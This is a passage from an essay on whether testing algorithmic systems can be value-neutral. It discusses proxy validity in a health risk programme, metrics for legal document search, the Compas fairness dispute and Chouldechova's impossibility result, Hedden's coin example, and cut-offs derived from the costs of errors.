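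Cost was a sensible choice, since sicker patients tend to spend more on health care. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* quotes the researchers as writing that this kind of bias "can arise from reasonable choices". They took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed them using data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they found a new target that greatly reduced the bias by combining predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions.

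The episode supports the view that the criteria can be largely neutral. Evidence exposed the fault, and the manufacturer accepted it without needing to be persuaded on moral grounds, apparently because both sides already thought that the programme should help sick people. The finding isn't value-free, since it depends on that belief, but nobody involved disputed the belief.

Their agreement may not go much further. An insurer that mainly wants to cut its bills has reason to look for patients with avoidable costs, who are not always the sickest. The programmes are also based on the assumption that patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, but a patient with several advanced illnesses may have great needs and gain little from the programme. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes the software's task as finding the patients who would benefit most. Doctors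 and philosophers have long disagreed over whether scarce help should go to the sickest people or to those it would help most, and better records would not settle that disagreement.

### Validity: whether a score measures what people say it does

Social scientists have long measured things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. They call these things constructs, and they call a measure valid if it measures what it is supposed to. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied this approach to software in *Measurement and Fairness*. They argue that many harms blamed on biased algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and its measure. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of an employer who uses past salary to measure the quality of employees. The employer's software would carry existing pay gaps between men and women into its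 ratings of quality.

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of validity. The table applies them to the health programme.

| Aspect | Question | Cost as a measure of medical need |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | Yes, because sicker patients tend to cost more |
| Content | Does the measure capture the whole construct and nothing else? | No, because cost also depends on access to care |
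| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | Agreement with other cost-based scores would prove little |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up some other construct? | Yes, it picks up racial differences in access to care |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that its makers did not use? | Poorly, because patients with equal predicted costs differ in health by race |
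| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers expect of the construct? | Doubtful, because it understates need in a group with worse average health |
| Consequential | What happens to people when others use it? | Sicker Black patients miss out on extra help |

Most of these questions are about facts, but Jacobs and Wallach say that to assess consequential validity, people must ask what kind of world they want to live in. A defender of neutrality could drop consequential validity and keep the other six. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue in *Making Intelligence* (2023) that values would remain even then, because someone has to decide which aspects matter most and what a measure should predict. For example, researchers defend IQ tests by showing that the scores predict health and success at school, and they choose these outcomes because people care about them. Such decisions matter most when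 the tests of validity conflict. In the health programme, several tests pointed to the same fault, so nobody had to rank them.

There is some disagreement about whether such tests would have caught the fault. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable measure of how much care patients use, and that the real fault was ethical. Cost does pass as a measure of use, but it fails as a measure of need, so the tests can detect the fault if someone first tells the tester that cost is supposed to measure need.

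Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, avoid the confusion by treating validity as a property of the conclusion that someone draws from a score, rather than of the score itself. They write this as M ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement M and the assumptions A together imply the inference I. Their procedure has four steps, and it works as follows for the health programme:

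1. State the inference. The hospital wants to conclude that the software finds the patients who most need help.
2. List the assumptions. The test patients must be a large enough random sample of the patients the hospital will score, and the developers must not have trained the software on them. Patients with equal costs must also have equal needs.
3. Gather evidence for and against each assumption. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that the assumption about costs and needs was false.
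4. Narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. The hospital can conclude only that the software finds the patients who will cost most.

The narrowed conclusion is one that people with quite different values could accept. It is also not what the hospital wanted to know.

Jacobs and Wallach think most of the constructs in their examples are relatively uncontested, although they name patient benefit as a possible exception. They distinguish disputes about how to measure an agreed construct, which concern assumptions, from disputes about what to measure, which concern values. They add that values also affect how a construct is measured. Still, the distinction helps to identify contested value choices, because a faulty proxy does not by itself show that anyone disagrees about the system's purpose.

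### Rearrest as a proxy for reoffending

Risk scores in criminal justice are harder to check. A judge may want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the records show only whether the police arrested the defendant again. The Compas risk score defines reoffending as a new arrest for a misdemeanour or felony within two years. As Jacobs and Wallach point out, this definition counts false arrests and misses crimes that do not lead to an arrest.

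An invented example shows how policing affects the proxy. Two districts each have 1,000 people recently released from jail, and 300 of them in each district commit another crime. Police arrest 60 per cent of the offenders in the district with many patrols and 30 per cent in the district with few.

| | Many patrols | Few patrols |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 300 | 300 |
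| Reoffenders whom the police arrest | 180 | 90 |
| Rearrest rate | 18% | 9% |

Software trained on these arrests would rate people in the first district as twice as risky, although people in both districts reoffend at the same rate. A test against next year's arrests would support the score as long as the patrols stayed where they were. Comparing the software with other risk scores wouldn't reveal the error either, because Jacobs and Wallach expect scores that rely on arrests to agree with each other. If the police then used the scores to decide where to patrol, the gap between the districts could grow.

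Obermeyer and colleagues could compare costs with medical records, but no equivalent record exists for crimes that the police never discover. Researchers can ask people in confidence what crimes they have committed, though some will lie. The IEEE committee says it is easy to find out when a released person commits a crime, which is too optimistic because some of those crimes also go undiscovered. The committee is right that nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Elsewhere it warns that measuring effectiveness against arrest rates may reflect and reinforce human bias.

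Jacobs and Wallach go further and say that software that uses arrests as a proxy "can only exacerbate racist policing practices". Their argument shows that differences in policing will affect the scores, but not by how much. That depends on how unevenly the police make arrests for a given crime. The effect is probably smaller for murder, which the police usually hear about, than for drug possession, which they find mainly where they search.

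A definition of reoffending that includes misdemeanours counts shoplifting as well as assault. If the court wants to protect people from violence, a count based on that definition would be a poor measure of success even if the police recorded every crime. Prosecutors, defence lawyers and shopkeepers may well disagree about which crimes justify keeping someone in jail, so defining reoffending involves a value choice that is likely to be contested.

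### "Effective" as a mixed claim

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls findings of this sort mixed claims. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, she defines a mixed claim as an empirical claim about a cause or correlation in which the definition of at least one term presupposes a moral, practical, political or aesthetic value judgement. Her examples include the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Psychologists can test this with surveys, but they first have to decide whether well-being consists of pleasant feelings, satisfaction with one's life or good functioning.

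Whether a claim of effectiveness is mixed depends on the system's purpose. "This software is effective at finding patients in need" is a mixed claim because deciding what a person needs takes a value judgement, while "This software predicts next year's costs to within 10 per cent" is not mixed. A broad definition like the IEEE committee's makes the claim mixed almost every time, because deciding what counts as "harm" also takes a value judgement.

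A mixed claim would involve values even if the evidence were complete, unlike the claims in Rudner's argument. For example, a hospital that knew everything about every patient would still have to decide what counts as need.

Defenders of neutrality have a good reply, which Alexandrova traces to the philosopher Ernest Nagel. In 1961 Nagel distinguished appraising something, which means endorsing a standard and judging whether the thing meets it, from estimating how far it has the features the standard describes. A laboratory can report that a blood sample fits the definition of anaemia without saying that anaemia is bad. Testers could likewise state a system's purpose in an "if" clause, and whether the system serves that purpose would then be a question of fact. For example, an insurer and a patients' group could both accept that if "effective" means finding the patients with the most chronic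 conditions, this software is not effective.

Alexandrova answers that someone still has to choose what goes into the "if" clause, and considers three ways a scientist might avoid choosing. One is to adopt the community's own definition. The IEEE committee similarly says that a system designed to be fair should follow the "prevailing notions of fairness that have legitimacy in society". But members of a community disagree, and any rule for settling their disagreement involves a value judgement.

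Another way is to report results under every definition. Alexandrova objects that well-being has too many definitions, including knowledge of God in some traditions. This objection is weaker for software. A court, for example, has only a few realistic uses for a list of likely absentees, and a tester could report on each.

The remaining option is to let philosophers or elected officials choose the definition and leave the facts to scientists. Alexandrova objects that value judgements come up throughout a study. If a health system defines need by chronic conditions, for instance, someone has to decide whether mild asthma counts as much as heart failure. She adds that scientists learn about values from their work, as when psychologists came to see attachment as crucial to children's well-being after studying orphans in institutions. That is a reason to consult testers about the definition,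 but it doesn't give them authority to settle it for everyone else.

### When people disagree about the purpose

The defender's reply works well when everyone involved has the same purpose for the system. The only questions left are then factual ones about whether the system serves that purpose, apart from any smaller judgements that come up during testing.

The "if" clause still prevents some pointless arguments when people disagree. A sheriff who wants to fill fewer jail beds and a prosecutor who wants fewer missed hearings can accept the same test results and see that they differ about aims. But they still won't have a shared verdict on the program. The court will buy one program and use it in one way, so a finding that it is effective for the prosecutor's purpose gives the sheriff no reason to support it. Some people may also object to the purpose itself, as happens in public consultations,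 and no test of effectiveness can resolve that objection.

A conditional finding is also easy to misread once a certificate or sales brochure drops the condition. Alexandrova describes two such dangers. One is imposition, where researchers build in a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. The other is inattention, where researchers fail to notice that they have made a value judgement at all. She tells of a British Treasury economist who insisted that "cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means". A developer who assumes that predicting costs is simply what a health risk score does would make the same mistake.

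Testing can favour one side even if every report is accurate and states its conditions. A supplier will usually pay for tests of the purpose its customers have in mind. If nobody pays to find out whether reminders would work as well as jail, the court will have good evidence for jail and none for reminders.

General-purpose systems such as chatbots create a further difficulty, because they have no single purpose to put into the "if" clause. Developers test them on collections of tasks instead, and someone has to choose the tasks. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) shows how much this choice varies between definitions of human-level AI. OpenAI's charter refers to outperforming people at "most economically valuable work", which leaves out unpaid work. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine must enter an ordinary American home and make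 coffee, which no chatbot without a body could do.

The weight of each task matters as well. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li compare two tests of language models. SuperGLUE averages the scores on eight language tasks to measure progress towards general language understanding. HELM covers many realistic uses, including the detection of abusive language, and reports several measures for each model. Its developers acknowledge that the choice of tasks and metrics reflects social values. SuperGLUE's average also depends on a choice, because it gives equal weight to all eight tasks.

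## Effectiveness: choosing the metric

A tester who knows what a system is for must still choose a formula for scoring it, and two reasonable formulas can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. According to the IEEE committee, document search has agreed metrics and sentencing does not. The mathematics can't explain this difference, because both kinds of software sort cases into two groups, and a tester can calculate recall and precision for either.

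### Recall, precision and F-beta

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Most of these documents are now emails and other electronic files. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that a search finds. If a company holds 1,000 relevant emails and the search finds 700 of them, recall is 70 per cent. Precision is the share of the found documents that are relevant. If the search returns one irrelevant email for every two relevant ones, precision is 67 per cent. When recall is low, the search misses evidence, and when precision is low, lawyers have to read many irrelevant files.

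Someone who wants a single number can combine the two in a formula called F-beta:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

The number β (beta) sets how important recall is relative to precision. When β is 1, the two count equally and the score is called F1. Unlike an ordinary average, F1 is low if either recall or precision is low. Suppose a search of 100,000 files, of which 1,000 are relevant, returns every file. Its recall is 100 per cent and its precision is 1 per cent. The ordinary average of the two is about 50 per cent, but F1 is about 2 per cent.

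Two invented systems show how much depends on beta.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| Precision | 50% | 80% |
| F1 (recall and precision count equally) | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| F2 (recall counts twice as much) | 0.78 | 0.72 |

System 2 scores higher on F1, system 1 scores higher on F2, and they tie when β is about 1.54. If there are 1,000 relevant documents, system 1 finds 200 more of them than system 2, but someone has to read 1,800 documents instead of 875. A plaintiff who thinks that one email could prove the case will want system 1, while a company that pays its lawyers by the hour may prefer system 2, and neither has misread the test results. Using F1 is also a choice, as is SuperGLUE's equal weighting of its tasks.

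### How document search got its metrics

Lawyers used to read the files page by page. By 2008, according to the IEEE committee, software could do much of this work, but few lawyers used it because they doubted that it worked well enough for them to defend its use in court. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began testing such systems in 2006, in a series of studies called the TREC Legal Track. Teams ran their systems on the same collection of documents, and the organisers measured recall and precision, among other things. Some systems scored about 80 per cent on both.

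In 2011, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack published a comparison of software and human reviewers, using results from the 2009 round. On average, the processes that combined software with some human review achieved 77 per cent recall and 85 per cent precision, compared with 59 and 32 per cent for people who read everything. The IEEE committee adds that scientifically trained experts had designed and operated the two winning systems, so the result does not show that any law firm could buy such software and do as well.

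A year later, Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck relied on this study when he approved using such software in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. Five women had sued an advertising group and its public-relations subsidiary for sex discrimination. The search covered about three million emails, and the subsidiary proposed to review only the 40,000 documents that the software ranked highest, at an estimated cost of $200,000. Peck refused to set a cutoff before anyone had seen the results. The women accepted the software in principle, but objected that the procedure included no standard for judging whether the search had worked.

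Their objection shows how narrow the consensus is. According to the IEEE committee, lawyers agree that recall and precision matter but have not agreed on how high they must be. The committee approves, because it thinks the required score should depend on the stakes. A court might demand very high recall in a securities fraud case that affects thousands of people, and accept less where proving a high score would cost more than the case is worth.

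### Who decides what is relevant

To calculate recall, someone must first decide which documents are relevant. In the TREC studies' interactive tests, a lawyer called the topic authority played the senior lawyer on the case and made that decision. Volunteers labelled samples of documents, and teams could appeal labels to the topic authority. In a real lawsuit, the side that holds the documents usually decides first which ones are relevant, though it may have an interest in not finding some of them.

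In a pay discrimination case, for example, the company might decide that emails about men's bonuses are irrelevant. The software could then ignore all of them and still score 100 per cent on recall. The women suing would say that it had missed the most important evidence. In *Da Silva Moore*, the defence agreed to show the plaintiffs how it had labelled the software's training documents, including those it considered irrelevant, unless they were legally privileged. This at least let the plaintiffs challenge the definition of relevance used to calculate the score.

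Opponents do not always get such access. The IEEE committee describes *Winfield v. City of New York* (2017), in which one side tested its own search and the other side doubted the results. The judge examined the test in private and found that it supported the search, but did not let the other side see it. The committee objects that the other side could not gain confidence from evidence it was unable to examine. The committee also points out that such test results are usually simple numbers, which a party can disclose without revealing the documents.

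### Why opponents could agree on the formulas

The IEEE committee gives the TREC studies much of the credit. The studies produced percentages that lawyers could understand, their tests were independent, and both scientists and lawyers took part. These things help explain why people trusted the numbers, but they don't fully explain why people with opposed interests accepted the same formulas.

One probable reason is that the law had already settled the main question of value. Court rules require parties to hand over relevant documents that are not privileged, and limit the effort to what is proportionate to the case. Recall roughly measures whether a party has met its duty to hand over documents, and precision indicates how much effort the party wastes. People who dislike the rules can't renegotiate them in every lawsuit.

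Many lawyers also request documents in some cases and produce them in others, so they gain little in the long run from a metric that favours one side. This is less true in employment cases, where the company holds nearly all the documents. That may be why the objections in *Da Silva Moore* came from five individuals suing a large company.

Cost gives both sides another reason to compromise. The company pays to search, and its opponents pay to read what it hands over. If they can't agree, they also have to pay to argue before the judge.

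Grossman and Cormack's result also didn't require anyone to choose beta. On average, the software beat the human reviewers on both recall and precision, so its combined score was higher however much weight recall received. If one system is better in every respect that people care about, they can agree that it is better without agreeing on what matters most. A choice between system 1 and system 2 would have left more room for disagreement.

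Recall and precision also work for newer methods. Earlier software learned from documents that lawyers had labelled, whereas a large language model can sort files using a written description of what is relevant. A tester can still take a random sample, ask a lawyer to label it and compare the lawyer's labels with the model's. Opponents may find a plain-English description easier to dispute than thousands of labels, provided they are allowed to read it.

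In document search, then, the choice of metric comes close to uncontested neutrality. It depends on valuing complete evidence and efficient use of time, but both sides value these. They disagree mostly about what counts as relevant and how high the score must be.

### The dispute over Compas

Sentencing lacks most of these advantages. Judges and defendants do not swap roles. The law usually gives judges several aims, such as punishment, deterrence and public safety, without ranking them. Mistakes can deprive people of their freedom or expose someone else to a crime, and these harms are much harder to compare than legal bills.

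The best-known dispute is about Compas, the program that scored Eric Loomis. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the following two years. It counted medium and high scores as predictions that a person would reoffend. Its main results were as follows.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
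| False positive rate: share of those without a new arrest who had a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share of those with a new arrest who had a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Precision: share of those with a medium or high score who had a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on the middle two rows and called the program biased against Black people. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Northpointe, the company that made Compas, replied that the program's predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Flores and colleagues added that, at each Compas score, roughly the same percentage of Black and white defendants reoffended, as Hedden (2021) recounts in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. A score is calibrated within groups if, for example,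 30 per cent of the people in each group with a 30 per cent risk score reoffend.

Northpointe and Flores reanalysed the records that ProPublica had used, but disagreed with ProPublica about which row of the table showed whether the program was fair. The two sides could have agreed on every number in the table. The lack of data on what jailed people would have done if released makes sentencing software hard to test, but it did not cause this disagreement.

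The committee's broad definition of effectiveness counts unfairness against a system, so nobody can establish that Compas is effective in that sense without taking a position on this dispute over a metric of fairness. Under a narrow definition, the dispute would have nothing to do with effectiveness.

### Why Compas could not satisfy both sides

In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the two demands conflict whenever base rates differ, unless the software makes perfect predictions. Her result follows from an equation that holds for any group:

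False positive rate = base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − false negative rate)

The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, as an example with invented numbers shows. In a group of 1,500 people, half reoffend. The software has a precision of 60 per cent and a false negative rate of 30 per cent.

1. Of the 750 people who reoffend, the software misses 30 per cent and flags the other 525.
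2. These 525 make up 60 per cent of everyone it flags, so it flags 875 people in total and 350 of them wrongly.
3. The 350 come from the 750 people who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 350 ÷ 750, or 47 per cent.

In a second group of 1,500, 40 per cent reoffend, and the software has the same precision and false negative rate as before. It flags 700 people, including 420 of the 600 reoffenders. The other 280 are among the 900 people who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is only 31 per cent. This gap in false positive rates can appear even if the programmers treated both groups the same way and had no prejudice.

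They could reduce the first group's false positive rate to 31 per cent, but only by changing its false negative rate or its precision. If they kept precision at 60 per cent, the software would miss 53 per cent of the first group's reoffenders instead of 30 per cent. If they kept the false negative rate at 30 per cent, precision for the first group would have to rise to 69 per cent, so a flag would be stronger evidence against a person from the first group than against one from the second.

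Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for risk scores. Given such proofs, nobody can reasonably demand that Compas equalise all the measures at once while the base rates differ, but the proofs don't show which demand to drop. The recorded base rates measure rearrest, so part of the measured conflict could come from differences in policing.

A standard measure of accuracy can be of little help in making the choice. In *Using Algorithms to Address Trade-Offs Inherent in Predicting Recidivism*, Skeem and Lowenkamp studied a matched sample of 67,784 Black and white people under federal supervision in the United States. They compared three ways of removing bias from an algorithm that predicts arrests for violent crime. Every version predicted about equally well. About 71 or 72 per cent of the time, a randomly chosen person who was later arrested for violence would have a higher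 score than one who was not. But the correlation between score and race ranged from zero to 0.21, and the versions struck different balances between equal precision and equal false positive rates.

A tester who looked only at predictive accuracy would have had almost no reason to prefer one version over another. Skeem and Lowenkamp therefore discuss what their findings imply for policymakers who put efficiency first and for those who put equity first. They also found that giving an algorithm access to race could maximize calibration and minimize the imbalance in error rates. Some people will see that as a good reason to use race, while others will think a court should not use it however much these measures improve.

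### Loomis and the value of accuracy

Loomis's appeal raised a similar question about sex. He argued, in part, that the sentencing court should not have relied on a program that took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court answered that including sex made the scores more accurate, because men and women reoffend at different rates. The court treated accuracy as a sufficient reason, but whether accuracy can justify treating two people differently because of their sex is a moral question.

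The court allowed judges to consider Compas scores but required that a written warning accompany them. The warning must include, for instance, that some studies have questioned whether Compas rates minority offenders as high-risk disproportionately often. A judge learns from this that people dispute the program's fairness, but not which metric to use in judging it, so two judges could read the same warning and draw opposite conclusions.

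Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, uses the Loomis case to argue that machine-learning systems are "value laden in ways similar to human decision making". The people who design them have to make decisions about trade-offs. These decisions reflect values and often affect people's lives, sometimes those of one group more than another. On this reading, the choice between equal precision and equal error rates is one of many such decisions. Another is whether to accept a less accurate program that a defendant can understand.

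Biddle's argument works against the claim that software removes values from sentencing, but it doesn't by itself show that people disagree about those values. Designers of document-search software face trade-offs too, and lawyers have found a way to accept them. The Compas case adds evidence of actual disagreement, because the parties knew the facts and still disagreed after the mathematics was clear.

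Some objections to Compas would apply whichever error rate was chosen. Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, sets biased errors aside and considers the right to be "treated as an individual". A risk score is based on how often people with similar characteristics reoffended, so a defendant may suffer for what others did. Jorgensen does not reject all statistical prediction, but she argues that people must be able to know which characteristics count against them and to avoid them, and that courts should not count unchosen characteristics or signs of social injustice as evidence of law-breaking. In her view, this rules out the most common uses of such tools in bail decisions. Equalising the error rates would not meet her objection, because a program can be equally accurate for every group while relying on characteristics that nobody chose.

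### Hedden's coins

Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria that people have proposed as requirements of fairness, and tries to show that a perfectly fair prediction can violate ten of them at once. If he is right, there are fewer fairness metrics to choose between.

In his example, each person receives a coin and goes to one of two rooms, both at random. Each coin has a label with its exact chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads the label, reports that chance as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50 per cent. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75 per cent chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5 per cent chance. In room B, 10 people have coins with a 60 per cent chance and 10 have coins with a 40 per cent chance. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as the labels indicate.

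| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of people whose coin lands heads | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Share of predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |

The algorithm is wrong twice as often in room B because more of the coins there are hard to predict. It ignores which room people are in and uses the best possible evidence about every coin. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates do not make a prediction unfair. This counts against both ProPublica's criterion and equal precision. Only calibration within groups survives, because a person whose coin has a 60 per cent chance of heads scores 60 per cent in either room. The base rates are equal, so the result does not depend on the conflict that Chouldechova identified.

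He also gives a reason to require calibration. Without it, the same score would mean different probabilities for different groups, which looks like treating people differently because of their group. But he thinks calibration is probably not enough for fairness, and allows that violating the other criteria may be some evidence that something is wrong.

This offers defenders of neutrality an attractive way to divide the work. A tester could check whether a score is calibrated, which is largely a factual matter once everyone has agreed on the outcome and the groups. The people who decide how to use the score would address inequality. Hedden suggests that they might set different thresholds for different groups, reform criminal justice or change the tax system, instead of expecting one algorithm to produce a just society.

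However, calibration is a weak requirement. In the two groups of 1,500, software could give everyone in the first group a risk score of 50 per cent and everyone in the second 40 per cent. It would be perfectly calibrated but useless for distinguishing between members of the same group. A court also needs a measure of how well the software distinguishes between people, and would then have to decide which mistakes matter.

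Calibration can also conflict with the requirement that a program ignore group membership. Hedden imagines a version in which the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that those in room A have a 10 per cent chance of heads and those in room B a 30 per cent chance. The algorithm can be calibrated only if it uses the room. Hedden would then be inclined to drop the requirement. People who object to the use of race or sex in sentencing would want to keep it, so even calibration, the only criterion his argument does not rule out, involves a contested choice.

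Other philosophers dispute the comparison with coins. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply that she wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They distinguish predictions based on data about one individual from predictions based on data about similar people. The label on a coin describes that coin, whereas a defendant's risk score comes from the records of other defendants. They consider the two kinds of prediction morally different, so fairness could require a criterion for people that it does not require for coins. Hedden accepts that coins are unlike people in many ways, but replies that one fair case that violates a criterion is enough to show that the criterion is not necessary for fairness in general. This is logically correct, but it leaves open whether the criterion is necessary in the cases that courts face.

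In *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, Beigang (2023) argues for modified versions of the rival criteria that no longer conflict. The impossibility result would matter less if people accepted the modifications, but ProPublica and Northpointe would first have to agree that the new versions captured what they had been arguing about.

### Justifying a metric by argument

Disagreement about metrics need not mean that the choice is arbitrary. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, propose a way to justify one. They point out that publishing every available metric does not solve the problem, because someone still has to decide whether the results are acceptable. Their method has two steps:

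1. Move from a concept to a conception. "Fairness" is a concept that people can understand in several ways, and each way is a conception. To choose between them, ask what purpose the concept ought to serve in the setting at hand.
2. Move from the conception to a metric. Identify what the conception treats as important, break it into things that a tester can measure, and give reasons for including and weighting each.

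Buijsman and Veluwenkamp discuss a bank that uses software to approve loans. They start from John Rawls's view that inequalities should benefit the worst-off. A false positive here is a loan to someone who cannot repay it. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, approving loans at the same rate for every group could harm the disadvantaged group, because some of its members received loans they could not repay and ended up worse off than with no loan. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp conclude that, on Rawls's view, the bank should focus most on false positive rates. In medical diagnosis, where a missed disease may do the most harm, the same reasoning could favour false negative rates.

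Evidence matters a good deal in this argument. Someone who wants to help the worst-off might have assumed that equal approval rates would do so, and the simulations give that person a reason to change metrics without changing values. Some disputes about metrics are probably factual in this way, and better evidence could resolve them.

Their insurance example comes from Baumann and Loi. Suppose that young drivers each cause an average of £900 in damage a year and older drivers £300, and that the two groups are the same size. Under what Baumann and Loi call chance solidarity, people who face similar risks share the cost of bad luck, so young drivers pay £900 and older drivers £300. Under risk solidarity, all drivers share one another's risks, so everyone pays £600. A tester can check premiums against either kind of solidarity, but no fact about accidents determines which one an insurer should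 offer.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge that competing conceptions of fairness may lead to different metrics. They think arguments about the purpose of fairness can help people choose, but expect these arguments to remain difficult in practice. They advise stating which conception an assessment uses and why, which amounts to declared neutrality. They also note that the argument from Rawls depends on his theory's influence rather than on a new defence of it.

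A more general principle, proposed by Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, meets the same difficulty. It holds that a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes have different statistical prospects of benefit or harm depending on socially salient but morally arbitrary traits. To apply this to Compas, someone must decide what justifies treating one defendant more harshly than another. If it is whether the person would reoffend, then everyone who would not should face the same chance of being wrongly flagged, as ProPublica wanted. If it is the risk of reoffending as far as the court can tell, then defendants with equal risks should have equal prospects, which is closer to the defence of Compas. People who accept the principle could therefore still take either side.

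*A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) reports that the EU's AI Act requires detailed documentation of why the performance metrics for a high-risk system are appropriate. This documentation can expose a careless choice, such as using overall accuracy for software that never flags anyone. It is less likely to settle a dispute like the one over Compas, because a supplier could defend equal precision and a critic could defend equal false positive rates with equally good reasons.

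## Setting the cut-off between errors

A judge with a perfectly calibrated score still has to decide whether a 30 per cent risk of a missed hearing is high enough to justify a reminder or a stay in jail.

### A rule for acting on a probability

Decision theorists have a rule for such cases. Let p be the probability that the defendant will miss the hearing, C_fp the cost of a false positive and C_fn the cost of a false negative. "Cost" here means any kind of harm, and the cost of a correct decision is set to zero.

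1. If the court flags the defendant, it makes a mistake only if the defendant would have attended. The chance of that is 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp.
2. If the court does not flag the defendant, the expected cost is p × C_fn.
3. Flagging is better when (1 − p) × C_fp is smaller than p × C_fn.
4. Rearranging this gives the rule: flag when p is greater than C_fp ÷ (C_fp + C_fn).

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. The cut-off depends only on this ratio. Jeffrey's calculation for the vaccine works the same way. Here, unlike in Rudner's argument, the ratio matters even if the probability is known exactly.

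The costs also have to be measured from the same baseline. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warns against cost tables that are "economically incoherent". A court's table would be incoherent if it included the cost of jailing people it flagged wrongly but left out the same cost for people it flagged rightly.

Evidence can move a cut-off a long way without any change in values. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1 per cent of patients a serious side effect. If a heart attack and the side effect are equally bad, the drug prevents as much harm as it causes for a patient with a 10 per cent risk, so doctors should prescribe it only to patients whose risk is higher than that. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth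 instead, the cut-off would fall to 5 per cent. A drug trial could test everything in this example except the assumption that the two harms are equally bad.

### What a cut-off implies about costs

The rule can also be solved for the ratio C_fn ÷ C_fp, which equals (1 − cut-off) ÷ cut-off. Someone who acts at 5 per cent treats a missed case as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and someone who acts at 20 per cent treats it as four times as bad. Someone whose cut-off is above 50 per cent treats a false alarm as worse than a missed case. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Applied to the probability of guilt, his ratio gives a cut-off of 10 ÷ 11, or about 91 per cent.

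A cut-off of 50 per cent gives both kinds of error equal weight. *ΔCt-informed, calibrated logistic regression accurately attributes mecA in Staphylococcus aureus-positive wound specimens* uses this cut-off to report results for a program that estimates whether a wound contains MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics. The researchers called it a "neutral and interpretable reference point", but they acknowledged the equal weighting and did not offer the cut-off as a rule for treating patients. A doctor who used it to decide treatment would be judging a missed MRSA infection to be no worse than an unnecessary course of drugs.

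For the invented court, raising the cut-off from 60 to 80 results in 65 fewer wrong flags and 25 more missed absentees, so it is an improvement only if missing one absentee is less than 2.6 times as bad as one wrong flag. Most people would probably prefer the lower cut-off if a flag leads to a text message, but many would want a cut-off of 80 or higher if it leads to jail.

A cut-off doesn't always show how anyone weighs the two kinds of error. The formula needs a calibrated probability, and a score of 60 out of 100 may not mean a 60 per cent risk. A budget can also fix the cut-off, as when a health programme has room for only 3 per cent of patients. The value judgement is then about how many places to fund. Some customers keep the supplier's default, as they can with Amazon's face-matching program Rekognition, which lets users change the match setting. But the people whom the system flags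 or misses bear the same consequences as if someone had deliberately weighed the errors that way.

A cut-off is easier to agree on when both errors harm the same person. A patient who may have cancer bears the harm of both a missed diagnosis and an unnecessary biopsy, so doctors can often set the cut-off according to the patient's preferences. In bail decisions, a false positive harms the defendant and a false negative may harm a future victim, so no one person's preference can settle the trade-off.

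People also set cut-offs for whole systems. Under a common test of discrimination in hiring, an outcome is unfair if any group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. An employer that interviews half of its male applicants must interview at least 40 per cent of its female applicants to pass. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, trace the figure to legal precedent and tradition, and report no empirical evidence that it represents unfairness better than 70 or 90 per cent would.

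Wilson and colleagues treat this as a gap in knowledge that more research could in principle reduce. That seems only partly right. Researchers could find out how many applicants each figure would affect, or how often a fair employer would fail by chance, but they could not work out from those facts how much inequality is too much.

### Net benefit

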